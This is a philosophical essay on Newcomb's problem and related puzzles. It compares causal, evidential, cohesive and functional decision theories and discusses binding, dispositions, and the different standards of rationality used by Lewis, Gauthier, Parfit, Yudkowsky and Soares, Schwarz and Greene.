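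The principle does help CDT elsewhere. Reed Richter extended the story of Death in Damascus in 1986. A man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted the man would go. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat the man if he is still outside, which would be a worse death. After a few steps towards one city, the man becomes more confident that Death is there, so he follows CDT and turns around, and soon he turns around again. He spends four hours wandering, thirsty and tired, before he hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

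| Case | Who loses without binding | Whether binding prevents the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | Followers of CDT, and of EDT if they think their choices are unrelated | Yes |
| Transparent boxes | Followers of both theories | For EDT, if she binds herself before she looks; for CDT, only if she does so in time to influence the prediction |
| Yankees and Red Sox | Followers of EDT | Yes |
| Walking between Damascus and Aleppo | Followers of CDT | Yes |
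| Newcomb's problem, predicted before birth | Followers of CDT | No |

The last row is only as damaging as the "Why ain'cha rich?" challenge itself. Meacham also considers a test from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which a theory passes if it would recommend itself to someone deciding which theory to follow. EDT fails this test in the transparent version, because before looking into the boxes its followers would rather be people who take one box whatever they see. But CDT passes when the prediction came before birth, because its follower sees no benefit in adopting another rule when none would change what is in the box. So the two-boxer can say that she has nothing to excuse in that case. She still has to persuade people that the money one-boxers get is irrelevant, and the Binding Principle doesn't help her do that.

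### A different problem

Meacham thinks we should reject the Binding Principle, and his argument compares it with an earlier attempt to defend CDT. In the Death in Damascus case, CDT seems to give no stable advice. Some defenders replied that the instability tends to disappear if you can use a mixed act. Meacham considers three ways of turning this reply into a defence of CDT.

He finds it implausible that people can always use mixed acts, because they generally don't have the chance devices they would need. Most people could find a coin, but Death must be unable to foresee how it lands, and they must be able to stick to the result. One could instead say that decision theory covers only agents who can randomise, but it would then be little help to people who can't randomise and want to know what to do.

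The remaining way is the **Mixed Acts Principle**, on which counterintuitive results are no reason to reject a theory if they arise only for agents who can't use mixed acts. Meacham replies that adding mixed acts changes the problem. Without a coin, the traveller has two options and almost no chance of living. If he has a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, he has infinitely many options, one for each way of weighting the coin, and an even chance of living. A theory that does well in the second situation may still do badly in the first. Being able to randomise is desirable, but so is knowing everything, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice by pointing out that an all-knowing person wouldn't have needed it.

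He thinks the same is true of binding. When someone objects that CDT leads Eve out of the Garden, a defender of CDT answers that she would have been fine if she could have bound herself. That is true, but it only means she would have been fine in a different situation.

This objection is strong against the principle as a general excuse, but it doesn't show that CDT gives Eve bad advice. Arntzenius and colleagues argue separately for their verdict, on the grounds that no single refusal would do her any good. Someone convinced by the advisers in their cubicles can deny that the result is a fault, and so doesn't need the Binding Principle. The principle matters to people who feel that something has gone wrong when a rational person knowingly brings about disaster one bite at a time, and who want to blame something other than the theory.

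### When an inability is an excuse

Meacham suspects that the Binding Principle sounds right because people confuse it with a more modest claim, that "ought" implies "can". If *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then failing to avoid it isn't a fault in any particular rule. He accepts this claim and a matching one about mixed acts. For example, if Death were infallible and could foresee even coin tosses, the traveller would die whichever rule he followed, so his death would be no objection to CDT.

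Neither claim excuses CDT in the cases that cause trouble. EDT doesn't produce the instability in Death in Damascus, even for someone who has no coin to flip, so a rule can avoid that problem without mixed acts. Some rules also keep Eve in the Garden without binding her.

A rule that avoids a given loss is easy to invent. "Refuse all apples" would keep Eve in the Garden, but it is hardly a serious theory of rational choice. If the existence of such a rule were enough to fault CDT, every theory could be faulted in the same way. Meacham therefore needs, and offers, a general rule with some appeal of its own.

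### Cohesive decision theory

His rule tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It asks her to compare complete strategies, each of which picks an act for every decision she might face. She values each strategy from the standpoint she started from, before she had learned anything about her situation, and then does whatever the best strategy picks for the decision in front of her. Meacham calls this **cohesive decision theory**, and the value of a strategy S is its cohesive expected utility:

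CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all the ways, w, that things could turn out. The term iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w. The term ic(w : S) is how likely she initially thought w was, supposing that she followed S. "Supposing" means different things in EDT and CDT, so each reading gives a different version of the theory.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with R = 0.9, on the evidential version, a strategy of taking one box whatever the agent sees is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both boxes whatever she sees is worth $101,000. If her strategy is to take one box only if it is full, the predictor could make either forecast come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty for her. So the agent takes one box whatever she sees, without having made any earlier commitment. In the baseball game, the same calculation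 favours the Yankees, because a strategy of always backing them is worth $7 when evaluated before any message arrives.

In Satan's Apple, taking every piece is worth −9, while taking the first 100 and then stopping is worth almost 1. No strategy is best, so Meacham allows any whose value comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit. Eve may therefore stop at some point, but she doesn't have to. Whichever piece Satan is offering, some allowed strategy includes it, so she could apparently take every piece without breaking the rule at any step. The theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen are stricter, since they can require her to stop if she planned to.

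Cohesive decision theory, as stated so far, isn't the kind of rule that the restriction on the Binding Principle allows, because its advice depends on the agent's initial state. Meacham has a second version that depends only on her present one:

CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)]

Here u(w) is how much she now values w, and cr(ic) is how likely she now thinks it is that ic was her initial set of probabilities. She calculates the strategy's value for each set that might have been hers and averages the results.

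Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on the probabilities she started with instead of those she has now. He answers that she doesn't ignore what she has learned, because a strategy can pick different acts for different information. Anyone who asks the question because they think acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by one's present probabilities is assuming that standard decision theory is correct. Meacham also admits that a person's actual first opinions are an arbitrary place to start, and prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence.

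Meacham gives two examples of the rule's drawbacks. In the transparent game, under the evidential version, a person who can see that the box is empty should still take only that box and get nothing. In the second example, an alcoholic loves the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she would start drinking if she went. EDT recommends staying at home, but cohesive decision theory recommends going, because the best complete strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory values each strategy as if she were certain to follow it. It would presumably also recommend that Professor Procrastinate accept the book review, even though he will never write it.

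The theory also helps a follower of CDT less than it first seems to. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, no strategy she follows can affect what is in the box, so the causal version should still favour taking both boxes. Only the evidential version makes her a one-boxer in that case, and adopting EDT would have done the same.

### What perfect agents can do

The excuse would look stronger if perfect rationality included the ability to bind oneself, because Eve's disaster would then result from a defect in Eve. Schwarz takes Arntzenius and colleagues to hold that ideally rational agents need this ability, and is "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea. In their own paper, however, they make the weaker claim that rational people should welcome the ability, but that lacking it is not a deficiency in rationality.

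Schwarz reports that in an earlier paper on the puzzle of the absentminded driver, he endorsed the view that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise. Meacham thinks this view is clearly false. In the usual version, a driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at the second he can't remember whether he has already passed the first. He gets 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second and 1 if he passes both. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. But if he drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit, he averages (2/3 × 1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 2/3 × 1), or about 1.33. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) finds that the solution depends on whether the driver follows CDT or EDT, and on how he should estimate which exit he has reached.

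The absent-minded driver does gain from randomising, even though nobody is trying to predict him, but only because he forgets. With a perfect memory he would leave at the second exit and get 4 every time. Someone who says that an ideal agent can randomise has to explain why the ideal includes perfect control over chance but not a good memory. Randomising also wouldn't remove every difficulty. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes one interpretation of the case in which the driver's decision stays unstable even when he can randomise.

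It is also strange to make an ability part of perfect rationality if perfectly rational people would hardly ever have a reason to use it. CDT never ranks a coin toss above the best definite choice. *Why Be Random?* describes randomising as having a marginal role at best on the traditional picture, such as breaking ties. Zollman's *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2019) considers various justifications for choosing randomly and concludes that all of them have consequences that are hard to accept. The case for binding is better in this respect, because CDT recommends binding to anyone who hears about the predictor in time.

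There is another reason to want ideal agents to be able to bind themselves. Schwarz remarks in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that one might expect a rational person to be able to rationally carry out any plan she could choose. Some forms of CDT violate this expectation. An agent who could bind herself would at least carry out the plan, though on Schwarz's account she would execute it blindly, without making a rational decision at each step.

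Meacham can't object to idealisation in general, since standard decision theory already describes agents who have a precise probability for everything and never make a mistake in arithmetic, and no human being is like that. But those idealisations don't change the decision problem, just as pupils' slips don't change the right answer to a sum. The acts open to the agent are part of the problem, so if we add binding to Eve's options, we solve a different problem from the one she faces.

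The ability would also have to be far stronger than any that people have. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with noticing how reliable it must be. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one anyway. Over infinitely many offers, she is practically certain to slip infinitely often and lose the Garden. Nobody keeps resolutions reliably enough to avoid this, so telling a person in Eve's position that an ideal agent would have bound herself doesn't help her decide what to do.

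Whether being unable to bind oneself excuses a decision rule depends on what a decision theory is for. If it is meant to give advice, its rule has to work with the abilities the agent has, and Meacham's objection seems decisive. If it is meant to describe a perfect agent, the description may include the ability to bind oneself, as long as the theorist can say why that belongs there and omniscience doesn't. But even a perfect agent can't bind herself in time if the predictor made its prediction before she was born. If she follows CDT, she will then take both boxes and probably find $1,000, and her defenders will have to say, as Lewis did, that there was never a million for her to take.

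## The standard of rationality behind each reply

Lewis's answer satisfies anyone who thinks an act is rational when it is the best available to the person choosing. Other philosophers judge the act by the plan behind it, or by how the person chose it, and reach different conclusions about the same two-boxer. Darwall (2022) uses the debate between Parfit and Gauthier to show that theories of rational conduct often differ because of a deeper disagreement about how rational action, rational agency and the good are related.

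Four standards lie behind the replies to Newcomb's problem:

- On the **act standard**, an act is rational if it has the best prospects of all the acts open to the agent when she chooses. Lewis holds this view, as does the philosopher James Joyce, and both measure prospects causally.
- On the **disposition standard**, an act is rational if it expresses a disposition or plan that was worth adopting. Gauthier and McClennen hold versions of this view.
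- On the **procedure standard**, an act is rational if it is the answer that the agent's decision procedure would do best to give, counting its results wherever someone runs the procedure or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend this view.
- On the **success standard**, an act is rational if it follows from the decision theory whose users do best on average in a fair test. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends this view.

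### Rachel and Irene

Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) has a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes, which Greene quotes. A rich psychologist who knows you well stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He warns you that he predicted your answer on Friday. If he thought you would refuse the bill, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account, and if he thought you would accept it, he put in nothing. Refusing the bill is equivalent to one-boxing, and it plainly doesn't put any money in the account.

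*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* reproduces a conversation Joyce imagines between Rachel, who takes the bill, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse money. She and the psychologist both knew this, so she reasonably believed that there was no million in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

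Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce thinks Rachel can consistently say yes, and should, because she would have been better off as the type who refuses the bill. Irene takes this as an admission that accepting the bill was a mistake, but Joyce thinks that doesn't follow. Rachel is wishing for Irene's *options*, since Irene had a million in the bank when she made her choice. With those options, Rachel would still have taken the bill, and she would have had $1,001,000.

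On the act standard, then, a person can regret her disposition and still have no reason to act against her own reasoning. Rachel can admit that she was able to refuse the bill and still defend taking it, because refusing would have left her $1,000 poorer.

If the psychologist is right only nine times in ten, Rachel can't be sure that $1,000 is the most she will get, but this doesn't weaken her reason for taking the bill.

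### Envying a choice

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Rachel's answer in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He holds that a rational person never envies somebody else's mere choices. Rachel might reasonably envy somebody's genes if a powerful being gave money to people who had them, because she can't choose her genes. But the predictor pays everyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Rachel envies only Irene's choice and should make the same choice herself.

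He also asks whether a two-boxer would want to spend an extra hour looking for a convincing argument for one-boxing, if she knew she would find one, take only one box and find it full. People usually think in order to find out which choice is best, so it would be odd to hope for a particular answer, and the question is awkward for a two-boxer who does. But a consistent follower of CDT would have this hope only before the examination. In the second room, she would expect to lose $1,000 if she were persuaded, so she would prefer not to hear the argument.

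In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell gives the philosopher's reply that Yudkowsky has confused a choice with a disposition. Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would like to have had Irene's disposition when the predictor made its prediction, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes.

Suppose Rachel could copy Irene's choice or her disposition, but not both. If she copied only the choice, the predictor would still have expected her to take both boxes, and she would get nothing. If she copied only the disposition, she would get $1,001,000. This supports Chappell's account of what Rachel envies. Yudkowsky can reply that a reliable predictor seldom lets anyone benefit from the disposition without making the choice, since it would foresee that the disposition would not last.

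In the online story *Rational Agents Win*, Irene tries to commit herself to one-boxing. Omega, the predictor, offers her two boxes and then destroys itself. The opaque box has a million dollars in it only if Omega expected her to leave the transparent box shut. Irene opens the opaque box, puts the million in her bag and starts to walk away, explaining that she committed herself to one-boxing. Rachel points out that nothing is stopping her from opening the other box, and that she would surely open it if someone held a gun to her head. Irene agrees and takes the extra $1,000. All this turns out to have happened in Omega's simulation of her. The real Irene opens the opaque box and finds it empty.

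In the comments on the story, its author uses Yudkowsky's advice against one-boxers. Once Irene has the million, she can elaborately justify leaving the $1,000 behind, or she can just take it. Several readers replied that if Omega is reliable, people who would take the $1,000 rarely find the million. Both points seem right, because the readers explain why Irene can't expect the trick to work, while the author asks what she should do if it already has.

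### The threat-ignorer

Chappell argues that a disposition can be well worth having even though it sometimes leads to a foolish act, and adapts Parfit's story of the bomb and the coconut to show this. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe sensibly shines them. Afterwards, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and makes it obvious to everyone that he will. Tom sees this the next day and leaves him alone. Later, a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both.

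Suppose that shining Tom's shoes costs Joe $10 a day and that, without the pill, he would do it for ten years, at a total cost of $36,500. Suppose too that Joe values his life at $10 million and that Tom has a one in a thousand chance of slipping up during that time. The pill then costs Joe $10,000 on average, which is less than the $36,500 it saves him. But if Tom does slip up, Joe gives up his life to avoid one $10 chore. On the act standard, Joe was rational to take the pill and irrational to ignore the last threat.

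Parfit reports Gauthier's answer that a pill that made Joe ignore every threat except a fatal one might not have been better, because any such exception might make the disposition less valuable. If Tom could see that Joe would give in after a slip, Tom could benefit from becoming someone who slips more often.

Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer in a case like this is rational to let the bomb go off, because the threat-ignorer had good reason to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. Under Gauthier's later test, people may drop a commitment that has made their lives worse, so Joe may shine the shoes if taking the pill has left him worse off overall.

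One could also defend Joe by saying that the pill leaves him unable to give in. Parfit would answer, as he does about Kate, the overworked writer, that only a disposition prevents it, and that this isn't the kind of inability that matters. He adds that if it were, and earlier causes determined everything people do, every act would be rational.

### Why a useful disposition might make an act rational

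One of Gauthier's two main arguments for moving from the act standard to the disposition standard is that people would be better off. Someone who thinks keeping a costly promise is irrational may need a drug or a hypnotist to become trustworthy, whereas someone who thinks it is rational can decide to keep her promises. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, someone who accepted Gauthier's view on Monday could resolve to take one box without expecting to reject the resolution on Tuesday. She would also escape the difficulty in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

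Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only when someone called Bertie does them while wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. Parfit also passes on an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to an early version of Gauthier's argument. In that version, Gauthier started from the view that people should do what is best for themselves and concluded that this view requires them to adopt his own view instead. Kagan objects that if the first view is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the first view is false, it doesn't matter what it requires anyone to believe.

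Gauthier's other argument comes from nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought that a country could be rational to intend to retaliate if attacked, even though retaliating would be irrational. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. But Parfit points out that the policy works through the intention, while the acts contribute nothing to its success and are only an unwelcome side effect. On this account, the predictor rewards a one-boxer's disposition, and leaving the $1,000 behind is an unwelcome side effect of having it.

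That account of what produces the money seems right, and it explains why Rachel can want the disposition without approving of the act. Gauthier could still say that a person who accepts a policy also accepts its disadvantages. But accepting a disadvantage doesn't usually mean refusing to avoid it when one safely can.

The disposition standard also gives less support to one-boxing than it first appears to. Greene notes that Gauthier's early rule, to do whatever it was once best to plan on doing, doesn't specify when the plan must have been best. The best plan is to take one box if the participant evaluates her plans from a time before the prediction, but to take both if she evaluates them from a later time. McClennen's theory sets this time as the moment when the agent makes her resolution. But a participant who first hears of the game in front of the boxes has made no resolution, so under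 McClennen's theory she should also take both.

### Rewards for what people do

Besides Tom and Joe, Chappell gives simpler examples in which people benefit from being irrational. A demon might scan people's brains and torture anyone whose rational ability is above a certain level, or somebody might pay you each time you honestly believed the conclusion of a bad argument. In either case, you would have good reason to become less rational, but that wouldn't make your later acts reasonable.

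One reader answered that these examples differ from Newcomb's problem because the demon rewards or punishes you for how you think, not for any particular act, whereas the predictor cares only what you will do. Another reader of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* compared being taxed for running one program rather than another to being taxed because pi is less than 10, since neither tax offers guidance about how to decide.

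Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction. They imagine a predictor who gives money only to people who follow the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They agree that it would be unfair to judge other rules by how they do in this game. But they think it is fair to reward a predicted *act*, since anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box, whatever her reasons. Greene calls problems of this kind **theory-extensional**, meaning that the rewards depend on a person's decision theory only through the acts it leads to. A test that broke this condition would be like a flu drug trial in which somebody poisoned all the patients who took the drug but none who took the placebo.

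The distinction is a good answer to the demon who tortures rational people, and it shows that Newcomb's predictor isn't paying for irrationality as such. Greene thinks two-boxers should stop suggesting otherwise and accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off. But the distinction doesn't answer the case of Tom and Joe, because Tom decides whom to threaten by looking at what people will do. It also doesn't exclude Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon also pays for a predicted choice, though in a different game.

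The two-boxer can also agree that the game is fair but deny that one-boxing is the better act, because the predictor pays people for what it expects them to do, not for what they actually do.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want to remove the conflict between a profitable disposition and a rational act. In **functional decision theory (FDT)**, the agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function that maps her beliefs and aims to an act. She asks which output would have the best results if the function gave it both here and everywhere else that something computes or accurately models the function.

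Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and add 6,288 to 1,048, both will show 7,336. Someone working out what one calculator would show would therefore expect the same answer from the other. Likewise, when an FDT agent imagines taking one box, she imagines that an accurate prediction of her choice would also be one box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she compares one-boxing with a 99% chance of a full box and two-boxing with a 99% chance of an empty one, so she takes one box.

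If functional decision theory (FDT) is the right way to reason, a person who thinks one-boxing is irrational should correct that mistake instead of finding a way to act against her reasoning. An FDT agent can one-box without a guard, a drug, or even a resolution made in advance.

EDT also recommends one-boxing without any binding, but it differs from FDT on the smoking lesion problem. This problem is like Spohn's example in which smoking is harmless, but with a lesion in an artery instead of the gene. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. In its usual form, EDT recommends that she not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. FDT recommends that she smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her decision and so doesn't depend on what she decides.

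To show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two chances to bind herself. She would be eager to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would have no interest in binding herself not to smoke, however early the offer came. This counts against the claim that one-boxing is just like giving up smoking to avoid the lesion. After the prediction, she would turn down both offers, and the argument doesn't show that she should take one box then.

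*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), an earlier version of these ideas, uses Parfit's story of a hitchhiker as a case with no strange predictor. Your car breaks down in the desert at midnight. Taking you home would cost the only other driver $20 in food and fuel, and he will do it only if you are going to pay him $100 when you get there. You can't lie convincingly, so if you will see no reason to pay once you are home, he can tell, and he leaves you in the desert. The driver only wants his $100, so he isn't rewarding irrationality, and people do treat each other according to what they expect of one another.

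A follower of CDT who is safely home has no reason to pay, and Yudkowsky thinks she will wish she were a different kind of agent. He claims only that CDT is "reflectively inconsistent" in such cases, meaning that an agent who used it to choose a decision procedure would choose a different one. He does not call her irrational, and he leaves readers to judge how much the inconsistency matters.

Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave $1,000 behind when the million is already in one's hands. Yudkowsky warns against relying on this sense of absurdity. He imagines an agent called Abby who, whenever she has exactly four options, picks the one that comes first in the alphabet. Offered an "eight percent chance of winning $100", a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000" and two other gambles, she picks the eight percent chance, which has an expected value of $8 instead of $9,000, and any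 other choice feels absurd to her. She discovers this fault in her reasoning by noticing that it conflicts with other principles she finds appealing, such as that having more options should never leave her worse off. She can also see that an agent without the fault would win more money.

Abby's example shows that a choice can feel absurd and still be right. But a follower of CDT can also recognise her mistake, because choosing the other gamble would *cause* her to win more. In the transparent game, leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't cause anyone to win more, so a two-boxer can appeal to more than a feeling.

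### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published much of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Its main example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. FDT advises you not to pay, because people who wouldn't pay are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane advice for someone who is already being blackmailed.

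The small price makes the advice look especially bad, but it also makes the example unusual. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, so each of them loses $1. People who would refuse do better on average only if she mistakenly approaches fewer than one in a million of them. If she asks for $100,000 instead, refusing is the better policy as long as she approaches fewer than one refuser in ten. At one in twenty, refusers lose an average of $50,000 and payers lose $100,000. But refusers who receive the demand still lose $1,000,000 when they could have lost $100,000, so Schwarz's objection doesn't depend on a low price.

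One reader suggested that the person receiving the blackmailer's demand can't assume she is real. If she would refuse, she may be only the version of herself that the blackmailer imagined before deciding to leave her alone. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reader's suggestion resembles Neal's argument about simulations, but Neal's argument works only if the predictor actually creates a conscious copy.

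Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, because that depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received a blackmail demand, those who follow CDT lose less, but followers of FDT may lose less if we also count the people the blackmailer leaves alone. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a person gets $1,000 more by following CDT, whether they see the million or an empty box. But at R = 0.9, two-boxers average $101,000 and one-boxers $900,000, because most one-boxers see a full box and most two-boxers see an empty one. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how it does across many decision problems, however people came to face them, though he doesn't claim he can prove that this is the better test.

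In another example, he is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. He would then be miserable for the sake of an existence he already has, while followers of CDT in the same position would stay childless and happy.

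A reader objected that this example leads to a regress, because each father needs a father who reasoned the same way, and the first one had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he didn't mean the link between father and son to be perfect, and that he couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

Schwarz also raises a more technical problem, which concerns what an FDT agent has to imagine. If the function in fact gives the answer "one box", she can consider two-boxing only by supposing that it gives a different answer, which is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement of this kind, so one could prove both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million. Slepnev's agent avoids such misleading proofs by threatening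 to falsify any proof about what it won't do. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition in general, and they acknowledge that this is an open question. Schwarz wonders why an agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

Finally, Schwarz thinks there is another way to design an agent who resists blackmail. She can follow CDT and be so proud that she would rather be ruined than give in. Refusing is then the best act by her own values, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters, since situations like it practically never arise.

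Changing what an agent wants is like binding her with a penalty, because both change what each act is worth to her. It is good advice for somebody building an agent, but it doesn't help a participant who cares only about money and wants to know what to do. On that question, Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

### Testing theories by their results

Greene tries to define more precisely what makes a decision theory successful. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests drugs by changing only the drug and seeing how patients do. A decision theorist can run a similar test in her imagination, but she has to decide what to change. If she changes only the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If she changes the decision theory that people use, and lets the predictor respond to it, users of a theory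 that recommends one-boxing end up much richer.

Both tests measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks that people who believe in causal reasoning can still favour one-boxing if they test theories instead of acts. He tests theories because we already blame a person's failures on weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck, and it would be odd to count her rationality as another handicap.

This approach draws partly on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. In one example, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they say the same word. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, and players who choose at random win half the time. Most real players say "heads", so they win much more often. Schelling concluded that whichever rule works best is a rational rule, whatever the explanation for it.

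Greene considers a test fair only if people have accurate beliefs and unlimited thinking power, and the rewards are theory-extensional. Under these conditions, a good theory should recommend one-boxing in both the standard and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. It should also recommend smoking in the smoking lesion case, since adopting a different theory wouldn't prevent the lesion. In Ahmed's story of Death and the merchant, it should recommend paying for the coin toss, because half of the people who pay survive and almost everyone who doesn't pay dies.

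Greene's standard differs from FDT when the predictor made its forecast before the participant was born. An FDT agent still takes one box, because the predictor modelled her procedure. But no theory she adopts can causally affect that forecast, so Greene thinks the case tests whatever process produces the agents rather than decision theories.

None of the older theories fully meets Greene's standard. Meacham's cohesive theory, for example, has to recommend smoking in the lesion case, so Greene thinks it must use the causal version of its formula. Its advice in Newcomb's problem then depends on how likely the agent thought it was, before she had any evidence, that the prediction was still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, she takes both boxes if that probability is below 0.001, and it is hard to say what it should be. Greene thinks FDT might solve this difficulty. He also suspects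 that no theory does best in every fair test, so the most successful theory depends on which problems people face.

A follower of the act standard can accept all of Greene's results but reject his conclusion. She agrees that one-boxing theories make their users rich, just as Rachel agrees that she would have been better off as Irene's type, but she denies that this makes an act rational. Greene's remark about handicaps won't persuade her, because she thinks she missed the million because of what the predictor had done, not because she chose badly.

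### Comparing the replies

The table applies each standard to the five replies in Newcomb's problem. The "act" is what the participant does in the second room, and the "disposition" is the standing tendency or plan behind it. A disposition counts as rational by a given standard if, by that standard, she has reason to acquire it at that point in the story.

| Reply | Act standard | Disposition standard | Procedure standard | Success standard |
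|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot": she takes one box against her own reasoning | Neither | Both if she is keeping an earlier resolve, otherwise neither | Both, and her reasoning was mistaken | Both, and her reasoning was mistaken |
| She binds herself early, by changing her character or resolving to take one box | Disposition only | Both | Both, though she needs no binding | Both, though she needs no binding |
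| She binds herself late | Neither | Neither for McClennen; unclear for Gauthier's early rule | Both, though she needs no binding | Both, but no verdict if the forecast came before her birth |
| She surprises the predictor: a one-boxer's disposition, then both boxes | Both, if she can manage it | Disposition only | Disposition only | Disposition only |
| She tosses a fair coin | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

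The last row assumes that the predictor follows Nozick's rule or Aaronson's. If the predictor instead fills the box for anyone more likely to take one box than two, deciding with a coin weighted slightly towards one-boxing earns up to $500 more on average than one-boxing, and only the act standard still counts against using the coin in the second room.

Some of the disagreements behind the table are about facts. People can disagree about whether a person can choose against her own judgement, whether she can form an intention she expects to abandon, and how often a last-second switch fools the predictor. Spohn and Neal disagree about whether she has really decided before the examination. Evidence on these points could change the advice without changing anyone's standard. For example, if switchers fooled the predictor 95% of the time, they would average $951,000, and Greene's test would favour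 switching.

Early binding, by contrast, produces almost no disagreement about facts. Everyone agrees it is worth up to $799,000, and that a participant who has resolved to take one box will later leave $1,000 behind. Parfit makes the same point about his dispute with Gauthier. Both think people should acquire dispositions that benefit them. They disagree only about whether the resulting acts are rational, which is a disagreement about what the word "rational" applies to.

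Supporters and critics of FDT disagree about what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This question doesn't fit neatly into either group. No experiment could settle it, but it isn't just about how to use a word, because FDT can't compare the agent's options without an answer.

The dialogue *Why one-box?* asks whether the dispute is only about words. Its two-boxer accepts that one-boxers are the winning *agents*, but credits a *decision* only with the winnings it causes. If one-boxers mean only that theirs is the better kind of person to be, the two sides agree. A reader objected that the two sides also differ in what they would do, since two-boxers would take both boxes. Separate words for a good disposition and a good act would clarify what Rachel and Irene are each claiming, but Rachel would still take the $1,000 in the second room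 and Irene would still leave it.
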